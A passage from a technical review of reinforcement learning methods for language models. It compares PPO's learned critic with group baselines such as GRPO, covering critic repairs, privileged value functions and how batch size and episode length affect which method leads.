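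The researchers blame PPO's critic, whose loss fell only from 0.251 to 0.213 during training. The critic probably predicted worse than a constant would have, and a critic that inaccurate adds far more noise than it removes. The rewards had a standard deviation of 0.128 at the end of training, so always predicting their mean would have given a mean squared error of about 0.016. If the reported loss is an ordinary mean squared error on the same scale, the critic's error was about 13 times as large, although KL penalties in the returns may account for some of it.

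Reddy and colleagues started every method at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. This may be much too low for a critic learning from scratch, and Zheng and colleagues gave their critic a rate more than three times that of the policy. The experiment is good evidence that an untuned critic can ruin PPO even when responses are short, but it is a weak comparison of what the two algorithms can achieve. They repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and GRPO again did best on every benchmark except BBQ, where all methods made the model worse.

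### Why these conditions favour the simple method

Short responses limit the variance of the gradient. Reference summaries in TL;DR have at most 53 tokens, and the Llama policies that Ahmadian's team trained with RLOO averaged about 60 tokens per response on HH. The variance bound derived earlier is proportional to length, so it is 68 times lower for a 60-token response than for a 4,096-token one. A critic's ability to tell good partial responses from bad ones is also less useful when credit is spread over only a few dozen tokens.

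Learned rewards also help because a reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so even a group of two nearly always provides some learning signal. With a 0-or-1 reward and a 10% success rate, both responses would get the same reward 82% of the time and contribute nothing to the gradient.

A strong starting model reduces the noise further. Ahmadian and colleagues found that, after the first token, their supervised Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that this keeps the gradient's variance low, though the effect of concentration alone may be modest. *The Optimal Token Baseline* uses a stand-in for a token's squared score that averages $1-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$. This average is almost 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens and at most about 0.64 for this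 model, which guarantees a reduction of only about a third, though the actual reduction may be larger.

The starting model probably affects the signal more than the noise. A policy that writes random tokens almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding, so its samples contain little information about what to change. A supervised model produces mostly readable answers of varying quality, which the reward model can rank. When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly to a pretrained model, its language ability deteriorated severely, even though they used the full algorithm with a critic.

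Fresh samples remove most of the need for clipping. All the methods in *Back to Basics* made two updates per batch, so half of REINFORCE's updates used text from a slightly older policy, without any correction, and it still did better than PPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as the number of updates per batch increased, GRPO's reward rose faster at first, but the share of clipped tokens grew and the updates became unstable. For most models, training eventually collapsed at eight or more updates per batch, even though GRPO has the same clipping rule as PPO.

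## Controlled experiments on repairing the critic

In several of the preference experiments, PPO may have done badly because its critic was poor, not because it used a critic. Other researchers have tested this by changing one part of the critic's training and checking whether PPO improves. They worked mostly on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program checks the answer, and the models' responses often ran to thousands of tokens, compared with a few dozen in *Back to Basics*. Hou and colleagues, who developed SAO for training agents, warn that their conclusions may not apply to RLHF outside agent tasks or to shorter episodes.

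Some of the causes these experiments identified do not depend on the kind of reward. A critic copied from a reward model undervalues unfinished text under either kind. A λ below 1 also weakens the final reward's signal at the same rate per token, although the total loss is smaller in a short reply. Two of the remedies are harder to transfer. One confines the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, but a reward model's scores usually have no fixed limits, and KL penalties in the reward widen the range further. The other gives the critic the correct answer, but a request for advice or a summary doesn't have one.

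### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues trained on past AIME problems, plus some difficult ones they constructed, and tested on questions from the two most recent years. With ordinary PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The answer checker did not favour short responses, so the team examined the advantages and found that they were more inflated for tokens earlier in the response.

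They traced this to the critic, which had started as a copy of a reward model and so undervalued unfinished text. The earlier analysis of bootstrapping suggests a different reason why low predictions lead to short responses, but with either explanation, correcting the predictions removes the problem.

The first remedy is value pretraining. The team sampled responses from a fixed policy, such as the supervised starting model, and trained the critic on their final rewards until its loss and explained variance showed a good fit. They then saved this critic and used it to start every later run. (Their instructions say that both quantities should become low, but a better critic has a higher explained variance.)

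The second remedy is decoupled GAE, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

PPO with both remedies, called VC-PPO, scored 49.0 on the AIME questions, compared with 5.6 for the baseline. In the team's ablations, both remedies were essential. The baseline run had collapsed, so the large gain shows how much damage a badly initialised critic can do, but it doesn't show that PPO with a repaired critic is better than training without a critic.

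### VAPO and plain PPO

*VAPO*, from the same group at ByteDance, compares a repaired PPO, also called VAPO, with DAPO, a strong critic-free method. Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME within 5,000 steps, about 10 points more than DAPO. Plain PPO scored about 5. Several VAPO runs gave similar results, and none crashed.

Only three of VAPO's seven changes concern the critic or its use: value pretraining, the separate values of λ, and a λ that adapts to the length of the response. The other four are a higher upper clipping limit, several responses per prompt, an additional loss that imitates correct responses, and a different way of averaging the policy loss. Implementations usually average this loss over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so each token of a 9,000-token response counts one-ninth as much as a token of a 1,000-token one.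 VAPO gives all tokens in the batch equal weight so that errors in long responses are corrected as strongly as errors in short ones.

The rise from 5 to 60 therefore doesn't measure the effect of repairing the critic alone. The 10-point lead over DAPO is more informative, because DAPO already had the higher clipping limit and the token-level average, though the lead still includes the effect of the imitation loss. *VAPO* reports that ablations confirmed that the techniques it borrowed from earlier work were necessary, but a technique that is necessary in the complete recipe might not be enough to make plain PPO work.

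*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a much simpler approach, ordinary PPO with λ = 1 and no KL penalty. The project trained a 32B Qwen base model that DeepSeek had also trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its model scored higher than DeepSeek's on the 2024 AIME, on a set of 500 competition problems and on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, after a tenth as many training steps. The two projects differed in other ways, so the algorithm may not account for the whole improvement.

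Setting λ = 1 everywhere gives the critic the same targets as in VC-PPO. A poorly initialised critic then adds noise to the policy gradient but no bias on fresh samples. Since one project succeeded with λ = 1 and another collapsed with λ = 0.95, the usual setting of λ probably caused much of PPO's trouble with long reasoning.

### One change at a time

The most detailed test of individual repairs is in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* by Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026). They first trained a 1.5B model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A good method should reach a success rate of nearly 100% on these problems, so a failure points to the training method rather than to a weak model or problems that are too hard. They also tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME to detect overfitting. They added the changes one at a time and generally kept the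 earlier ones, so each result shows what a change adds to those before it.

With PPO's clipping and λ = 1, the reward rose at first and then collapsed. Training became stable when DPPO's rule replaced clipping. DPPO limits the absolute change in a sampled token's probability, whereas PPO limits the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Under PPO with ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before clipping, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Under DPPO with a limit of 0.1, the same tokens could rise to 0.11 and 0.9.

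At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so this collapse probably came from the update rule. It also fits the finding in *Unlocking the Critic* that PPO was stable only with one update per batch, since these runs made four.

**Bounded predictions.** Lowering λ to 0.99 made even DPPO unstable. The team kept this setting as a stress test, because it lets the critic's errors into the policy's advantages. They found that the critic, whose output was an unrestricted number, often predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. They passed its raw output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the range of rewards:

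$$\hat V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\right).$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, a raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.75 and 10 becomes 0.97. With this change, the success rate in training approached 100% even at λ = 0.99.

**Observed rewards as targets.** Next, following VC-PPO, the team trained the critic with λ = 1 and left the policy's λ at 0.99. Training became faster and steadier. The test also showed that explained variance can mislead. Before the change, it rose to nearly 1 while the policy's training was still unstable. The team had computed it against targets with λ = 0.99, which consist mostly of the critic's own earlier predictions. A thousand tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.00004 in such a target. A critic can match these targets almost perfectly and still predict the outcome poorly, so a training log should compare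 its predictions with observed rewards.

Many PPO implementations subtract the mean of the batch's advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. A success then has an advantage of 0.01 and a failure −0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it turns the failure's advantage into about −10. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the same calculation gives −1. The updates therefore don't shrink as the policy approaches its best performance, and dividing also amplifies random errors in the advantages. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. Without this rescaling, training success was about the same and accuracy on the AIME was higher.

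The policy learned the training problems fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its AIME accuracy peaked early and then fell. With λ = 1, accuracy did not fall, but the policy learned more slowly. The rule from *VAPO* that adapts λ to length gave the best compromise, with its range parameter α set to 0.4 instead of 0.05.

### The recipe on larger problems

Qi and colleagues call the complete recipe BPCO. They compared it with a group baseline of 16 responses per prompt and with an ordinary critic that already used separate values of λ and the length-adaptive rule. All three methods used DPPO and the same number of responses per iteration. BPCO differed from the ordinary critic only in its bounded predictions and unscaled advantages, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons of critic training.

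BPCO did better than both alternatives when the team trained the 1.5B model on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. In a version of BPCO whose critic also saw the answers, removing the bound on predictions slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy. Restoring the rescaling of advantages made little difference, probably because the policy was still far from solving every problem.

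The experiments also included two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. On the post-trained model, the ordinary critic stopped improving AIME accuracy after 100 steps, while BPCO went on to beat the group baseline. On the base model, BPCO and the group baseline performed about equally well. BPCO's advantage over an ordinary critic is therefore more consistent than its advantage over the group baseline, which uses no critic.

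Their last experiment is the closest to preference training. A 4B model answered open-ended requests, and another language model scored each answer against a list of criteria written for that request. BPCO learned faster than the group baseline, which eventually caught up. Training with the ordinary critic ended at a slightly lower score. These results suggest that a repaired critic can work when a language model judges the answers, but they don't show that it leads to a better final policy. The comparisons also leave out the resources needed to train the critic, as the team acknowledges.

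### Information hidden from the policy

A critic is needed only during training, so it can take inputs that the policy never receives. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, call this a privileged value function. In one of their tasks, the policy fills in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time, while the critic also receives the solved grid. To judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle, but the privileged critic only has to compare the grid with the solution.

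Using the hidden information in the baseline doesn't bias the gradient if that information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. This is the same condition derived earlier for any baseline. The policy can't see the hidden information, so its next-token probabilities don't depend on it, and the term that the baseline multiplies still averages to zero.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write 4 or 7 in a cell, and only 7 leads to a solved puzzle. The solution shows that 7 is right but not which number the policy will write, so a critic given the solution predicts 0.5. This produces the correct advantages, 0.5 for 7 and −0.5 for 4. If the critic is also given the checker's verdict on this move, it predicts 1 after a 7 and 0 after a 4, so both advantages become zero and the policy learns nothing. A critic's input may therefore include a reference answer, a marking scheme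 or other responses to the same prompt with their rewards, but not later tokens of the response being judged or feedback on them.

As with any critic, errors in its later predictions can still bias the gradient when λ is below 1.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4B model at λ = 1, with two runs per method on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and three on the other tasks.

| Task | Responses per prompt | What the privileged critic saw | Ordinary critic compared with the group mean |
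|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 1 | The answer | No group mean available |
| Reasoning puzzles | 8 | The answer | Better |
| Predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku over many turns | 4 | The solved grid | Worse |

Training with the privileged critic gave the highest reward on every task, and its explained variance was always higher than the ordinary critic's. Both improvements were largest on Sudoku and smallest on the puzzles with eight responses per prompt. The program task is the most relevant to preference rewards because its only hidden information was other responses and their scores, which any group method already generates.

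A perfect critic would gain nothing from seeing the solution or other responses to the same prompt, because the solution follows from the puzzle and the other responses don't affect how this one will end. The extra information helps a limited network by making the prediction problem easier. The improvement may therefore disappear when the problem is already easy or when the critic can't use the additional text.

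Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic extra information had limited benefits. On the larger set of 40,300 mathematics problems, showing it the reference answer helped, and official solutions helped a little even though only 7,300 problems had them. On the set of 1,460 problems, showing the critic the answer made the policy improve faster but overfit sooner. When a language model judged the answers, showing the critic the marking criteria raised its explained variance but not the policy's reward.

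### Mixing the critic with a group mean

*Le Critique* also contains a remedy for critics that are still inaccurate. EVPO switches between the critic and the mean reward, while the new method, TETHER, mixes them. With $B$ for the leave-one-out mean and $\hat V$ for the critic's prediction, the baseline is $(1-\rho)B+\rho\hat V$. The ideal weight depends on errors that nobody can observe directly, but least squares can estimate it from the rewards:

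$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-B)(\hat V-B)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V-B)^2\big]},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, a leave-one-out mean of four has an error variance of 0.03. If the critic's is 0.04 and the two errors are independent, then ρ is 0.43 and the error variance of the mixture is 0.017. The mean squared advantage falls to 0.107, compared with 0.12 for the group mean alone and 0.13 for the critic alone.

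TETHER starts at ρ = 0 and uses a weight estimated from earlier batches, since fitting it to the current rewards would make the baseline depend on the response being scored. It did better than the ordinary critic on all four of Venkatraman and colleagues' tasks. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku. The critic eventually received more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, so it had become useful by then. The team suspects that relying on it too early had slowed the run that used the ordinary critic.

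They also tested a λ of 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token response with about 40% of the final reward's signal. This gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 with both kinds of critic, though with only two runs each. Many earlier studies, including the λ sweep in *Back to Basics*, compared 1 with values such as 0.95, so they could not have detected a benefit from values this close to 1. Other teams have also moved λ closer to 1. For a long response, the length-adaptive rule leaves the first token with about 0.0000002% of the final reward's signal in VAPO, 8% in BPCO and 51% in SAO.

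### One rollout per prompt

SAO, the method of Hou and colleagues, depends on the critic more than these methods do because it trains on one episode per prompt. The team updated the critic twice for every policy update so that it could keep up with the changing policy. They froze the critic's attention layers, which had produced unusually large gradients, and trained its mixture-of-experts layers. When tool output interrupts an agent's text, SAO computes advantages from one piece of the agent's text to the next and skips the tool output, which the policy didn't generate.

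The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests for a 30B model that can run Python code. The first row is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's rule for discarding tokens | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
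| SAO with the whole critic trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| One response, with the mean of the prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |

SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes mostly from its rule for discarding tokens whose probability has changed too much. Adding this rule to GRPO raised the scores by 9.3 and 16.0 points, and switching to SAO added another 3.8 and 4.0. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, GRPO with the rule solved 27.0% of the tasks and SAO solved 29.8%, starting from 23.0%.

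The evidence for individual repairs is uneven. Freezing the attention layers changed scores by 6.7 points on one test and 0.3 on the other, while the second critic update changed them by 2.3 and 5.0. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem, even though the team averaged 16 attempts at each. The evidence that training on single episodes needs a good critic is stronger, because the running mean of past rewards left the model roughly where it started.

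Training with VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps in this system, although its developers had reported that it was stable. The policy here changes while episodes are still in progress, which did not happen in VAPO's original tests. VAPO clipped almost no tokens during the run, so Hou and colleagues attribute the collapse to outdated samples that its clipping failed to exclude. Changing the critic alone would not have removed those samples.

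Hou and colleagues also tried a writing task in which a language model gave each text a reward of 1 only if it was good and in the preferred style. They changed the preferred style twice during training. With a critic, the policy's reward recovered quickly after each change. It recovered more slowly and to a lower level when the baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards for the old style. This favours a critic when preferences change during training, but most RLHF runs use a fixed reward model.

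The team considers large-scale value pretraining essential to SAO, but their ablation tables don't include a version without it. They also haven't released the pretrained critic, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment.

### Reproducing SAO without its pretrained critic

In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SAO without value pretraining. Their version, LiSAO, starts the critic as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains it for ten steps before the first policy update. They kept SAO's frozen attention layers and two critic updates, then trained 4B models for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with and without a Python tool. Their improved method, Li²SAO, starts with groups of eight responses per prompt and switches to one once the critic is accurate enough. The table gives average accuracy on the AIME from 2024 to 2026.

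| Method | Text only, step 100 | Text only, step 500 | Python tool, step 100 | Python tool, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

GRPO finished ahead of LiSAO on plain reasoning and behind it when the model used a tool. Both final differences are small. The three competitions have 90 problems in total, so a lead of 1.4 points is little more than one problem. LiSAO's early deficit is much larger and supports the view of Hou's team that an untrained critic is a serious handicap.

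A likely reason is that the critic was still inaccurate when policy updates began at step 10, with explained variance of about −3 on plain reasoning and −5 with the tool. Explained variance reached zero only around steps 30 and 36 respectively, so the early updates used a baseline much worse than a constant. This explanation fits the tool task, where LiSAO was behind from the start. It fits plain reasoning less well, because there LiSAO fell behind GRPO after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a group mean provides most of what is useful on single-turn problems, whereas a critic can separate an early plan from a later mistake in a long tool session.

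During its first phase, Li²SAO trains the policy with a group baseline and trains the critic on each reward minus the group's mean. If six of eight responses succeed, the targets are 0.25 for a success and −0.75 for a failure. The critic therefore can't reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are easy, a weakness of the critics in the measurement studies. After the first phase ends, at step 142 on plain reasoning and step 137 with the tool, the critic trains on ordinary rewards and must also learn how difficult the prompts are.

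Li²SAO's lead over GRPO at step 100 can't be due to a better critic, because both methods were still using a group baseline for the policy. But to limit updates, GRPO used ordinary clipping with a raised upper limit, while Li²SAO used SAO's rule for discarding tokens. That rule greatly improved GRPO in Hou and colleagues' experiments. Without a GRPO run that uses it, we can't tell how much of the final lead of LiSAO or Li²SAO comes from the critic.

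### Causes, remedies and replication

The table lists the main causes of instability. The last column gives supporting evidence for each remedy from teams other than the one that proposed it or first tested it on language models.

| Failure | Evidence | Remedy | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic starts with badly wrong predictions | Responses shortened in Yuan and colleagues' runs, and explained variance began at −3 to −5 in Bai and colleagues' | Train the critic first, or begin with a group baseline | Zheng's and Pan's teams found that training the critic first helped; Qi and colleagues saw no benefit on a small problem set |
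| The final reward fades from the critic's targets | The critic fitted its own predictions while the policy stayed unstable | λ = 1 for the critic | Qi and colleagues tested it separately and confirmed the benefit |
| Critic errors bias the policy's advantages | DPPO was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at 0.99 | λ = 1, or a λ adapted to length | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* for λ = 1, and Qi and colleagues for adaptation |
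| Predictions fall outside the range of rewards | Extreme values appeared in unstable runs | Bound the critic's output | TPPO's ablation also favoured a critic whose predictions stayed in range |
| Rescaling enlarges small advantages | Rescaled advantages grew as the policy approached a perfect score | Keep the original scale | None among these studies, and the benefit was modest on a larger problem set |
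| The critic lags behind the policy or has very large gradients | Accuracy fell without SAO's changes, by amounts that varied between tests | Two critic updates per policy update, and frozen attention layers | Bai and colleagues adopted both but did not test them separately |
| The critic can't work out the answer | Explained variance was low on Sudoku | Give the critic information hidden from the policy | Qi and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues both found gains, with exceptions |
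| The policy changes too far from the one that generated the text | PPO collapsed at λ = 1, and VAPO collapsed on outdated samples | DPPO, a rule for discarding tokens, or one update per batch | Several teams found that a stricter or different limit helped, but they used different rules |

The last failure can be mistaken for a fault of the critic when a PPO run collapses. Value flattening, which the measurement studies found, can also keep a critic inaccurate after these repairs.

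The favourable results for each new method come mainly from the team that proposed it, although some of the comparisons were well matched. Qi and colleagues changed only two components of the ordinary critic, and Venkatraman and colleagues used the same policy settings for every baseline within a task. VC-PPO and VAPO come from overlapping groups at ByteDance, so VAPO's success is not independent confirmation of VC-PPO. Two of the researchers behind SAO worked on it as interns at Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Bai and colleagues, an outside group at the retailer JD.com, also tested SAO, but with a much smaller model and without the part its developers called essential.

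The separate λ for the critic is the repair with the best support, because Qi and colleagues tested it on its own, with different code and a different model. It is also the easiest to carry over to preference rewards, since it doesn't require a known range of rewards or a correct answer.

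## Matched comparisons across batch size and task length

A critic is useful mainly because it makes the gradient less noisy, but a larger batch does that too. The benefit of a repaired critic at one batch size may therefore disappear at another, and most teams that reported a benefit tested only one batch size. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO over a wide range of batch sizes in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. Both methods used the same policy objective, starting policy and number of rollouts per update, but they estimated advantages differently.

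### How batch size can reverse the order

Common optimisers largely ignore the length of the gradient, so its direction matters most. A cosine of 1 between an estimated gradient and the true gradient $g$ means that they point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular. Let $\mu$ be the average of a method's gradient estimates over many batches, and $V$ the variance contributed by a single rollout. Wei and colleagues describe each method by two numbers,

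$$c=\cos(\mu,g),\qquad \nu=\frac{V}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The alignment $c$ measures how well the method would do with unlimited data. Bias from a faulty critic lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much individual rollouts scatter around the average.

For a batch of $B$ independent rollouts, the estimate $\hat g_B$ has an average component of $c\|\mu\|$ in the direction of $g$, and its mean squared length is $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

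$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The approximation is good when the length of the batch gradient varies little between batches. As $B$ grows, the noise term shrinks to zero and the cosine approaches its upper limit, $c$.

If PPO has both lower alignment and lower noise than GRPO, the two curves can cross. Setting the two cosines equal, with subscript P for PPO and G for GRPO, gives the crossover batch size

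$$B^*=\frac{\nu_G/c_G^2-\nu_P/c_P^2}{1/c_P^2-1/c_G^2}.$$

As an invented example, suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, while PPO with heavy bootstrapping has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$. The crossover is then $B^*=(1{,}000-156.25)/0.5625=1{,}500$. With lighter bootstrapping, PPO might have $c=0.95$ and $\nu=500$, which moves the crossover to about 4,130.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
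|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

At a batch size of 10,000, GRPO is only slightly ahead of lightly bootstrapped PPO, and the two could easily look tied in training. If a longer task doubled every noise scale, each crossover would occur at twice the batch size. A critic used only as a baseline, with λ = 1, has the same alignment as an unbiased group baseline. If the critic is also less noisy, the model predicts that it stays ahead at every batch size, though its lead shrinks as the batch grows.

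The formula describes one step from a fixed policy. It doesn't cover what happens when the two methods train for hundreds of updates and their policies diverge. AdamW also scales each parameter's update separately, which weakens the link between the cosine and actual progress.

### The shared set-up

In these experiments, "PPO" means a critic with GAE and "GRPO" means a group baseline. Both replace PPO's clipping with the token-discarding rule described earlier, which had no effect in the control tasks.

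The language-model runs had no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, so they compare two ways of reducing noise when β = 0. If the reward included a KL penalty, the critic would also have to predict later penalties.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
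| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PPO used the length-adaptive λ from *VAPO* with three values of α, where a smaller α means heavier bootstrapping. GRPO usually sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and PPO sampled one, so a PPO batch contained up to 16 times as many different prompts as a GRPO batch of the same size.

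The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy uses one motor to swing a pole upright, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six controls. The team withheld the reward until the end of each episode, as in most language-model training.

### Which method led

Wei and colleagues count a method as leading if its mean score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The table gives the smallest batch size from which GRPO led at every larger size tested, or from which PPO no longer led.

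| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
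| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO's lead ends at 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | PPO's lead ends at 1,024 | PPO's lead ends at 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

In Pendulum, lengthening the episode from 5 to 200 actions moved the crossover against heavily bootstrapped PPO from a batch size of 4 to 65,536. HalfCheetah showed the same pattern when PPO bootstrapped lightly. With α = 0.1, however, PPO lost its lead earlier at 200 actions than at 25, although GRPO never overtook it. Longer episodes therefore don't always help PPO if its advantages rely on an inaccurate critic.

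Some of the thresholds depend on the statistical rule for what counts as a lead. In mathematics at a batch size of 256, PPO scored 47.3% with α = 0.5 and 47.2% with α = 1.5, against 46.5% for GRPO. Only the α = 0.5 result counts as a lead, because the three runs with α = 1.5 varied more. The difference between batch sizes of 256 and 1,024 in the table is therefore weak evidence about bootstrapping.

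In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping (λ = 1) gave scores within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's benefit in these tasks came from its use as a baseline.

### Gradient measurements

The control tasks take little enough compute that the team could freeze the policy at each checkpoint and estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. They then applied both methods to new rollouts from the same policy, so differences between the gradients could not come from differences between training runs.

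With $c$ and $\nu$ estimated from batches of 65,536 rollouts, the formula predicted the cosine at six smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. It was less accurate for small batches, especially in Pendulum, where the median error was 0.047 for batches of 16.

In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and the gap widened most with heavy bootstrapping. With its critic, PPO had a lower noise scale than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, it was no better than GRPO on either alignment or noise scale, so the formula gives it no advantage at any batch size.

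The noise scale of GRPO's gradient also rose with the length of the episode.

| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

The increase is uneven. An eightfold increase in length, from 25 to 200 actions, only doubled the noise scale in HalfCheetah and raised it by about a fifth in Pendulum. The earlier bound on variance allows growth in proportion to length but does not require it. The Pendulum policies also came from runs with different batch sizes, which may account for some of the irregularity. HalfCheetah was noisier than Pendulum at every length, so we can't predict the batch size GRPO needs from the number of actions alone.

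### Mathematics and terminal agents

The mathematics models trained on 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The terminal agents ran commands in an isolated computer environment, and hidden tests of the environment's final state determined their reward. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the average scores were 20.0% for mathematics and 18.0% for terminal tasks.

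| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
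| Terminal agents, 128 | 29.1% | Not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal agents, 512 | 32.9% | Not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal agents, 2,048 | 38.9% | Not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. GRPO led or tied every PPO setting at 1,024 and 4,096. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. PPO with α = 1.5 scored about as well with 512 rollouts per update as GRPO with 2,048.

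GRPO does worse at the smallest batch partly because its groups are so small. A batch of 4, which few developers train with, contained two problems with two responses each. The base model solved 15.3% of the validation problems, so at least 74% of such pairs would initially get two equal rewards and contribute nothing to the gradient. More than half of the first batches would therefore contain no learning signal. PPO avoids this because its critic provides a baseline for computing an advantage even for a single response.

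The ties at large batches may also be partly due to a limit on what the models could learn. Raising GRPO's batch from 1,024 to 4,096 quadrupled the amount of data without improving its test score. Scores kept rising on validation problems similar to the training set, where PPO with α = 1.5 finished ahead of GRPO, by 57.5% to 56.8%. Such a limit can't explain why heavily bootstrapped PPO stayed more than a point behind on the tests. Bias in its gradient is a more likely cause.

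### GPU-hours and the fixed learning rate

A terminal agent trained by PPO at a batch size of 128 scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch size of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. At a batch size of 2,048, where all scores were about equal, GRPO used 18–29% less compute than PPO. The advantage shifted similarly in mathematics, with PPO more efficient at small budgets and GRPO at large ones.

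The estimates cover generation, training of the policy and critic, and copying the updated policy to the machines that generate text. They leave out the one-time pretraining of the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal agents. Adding all of it to the single run at a batch of 128 would raise PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still well below 342. The estimates also leave out the processors that run the agents' commands. Counting those would favour PPO in this comparison, because it ran a quarter as many episodes.

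But each terminal run made 200 updates whatever its batch size, so GRPO at 512 used four times as much data as GRPO at 128. Wei's team did not test whether GRPO could reach the same score with a batch of 128 and more updates. If it could, the longer run might have needed less compute than the one with larger batches, which would change the compute comparison.

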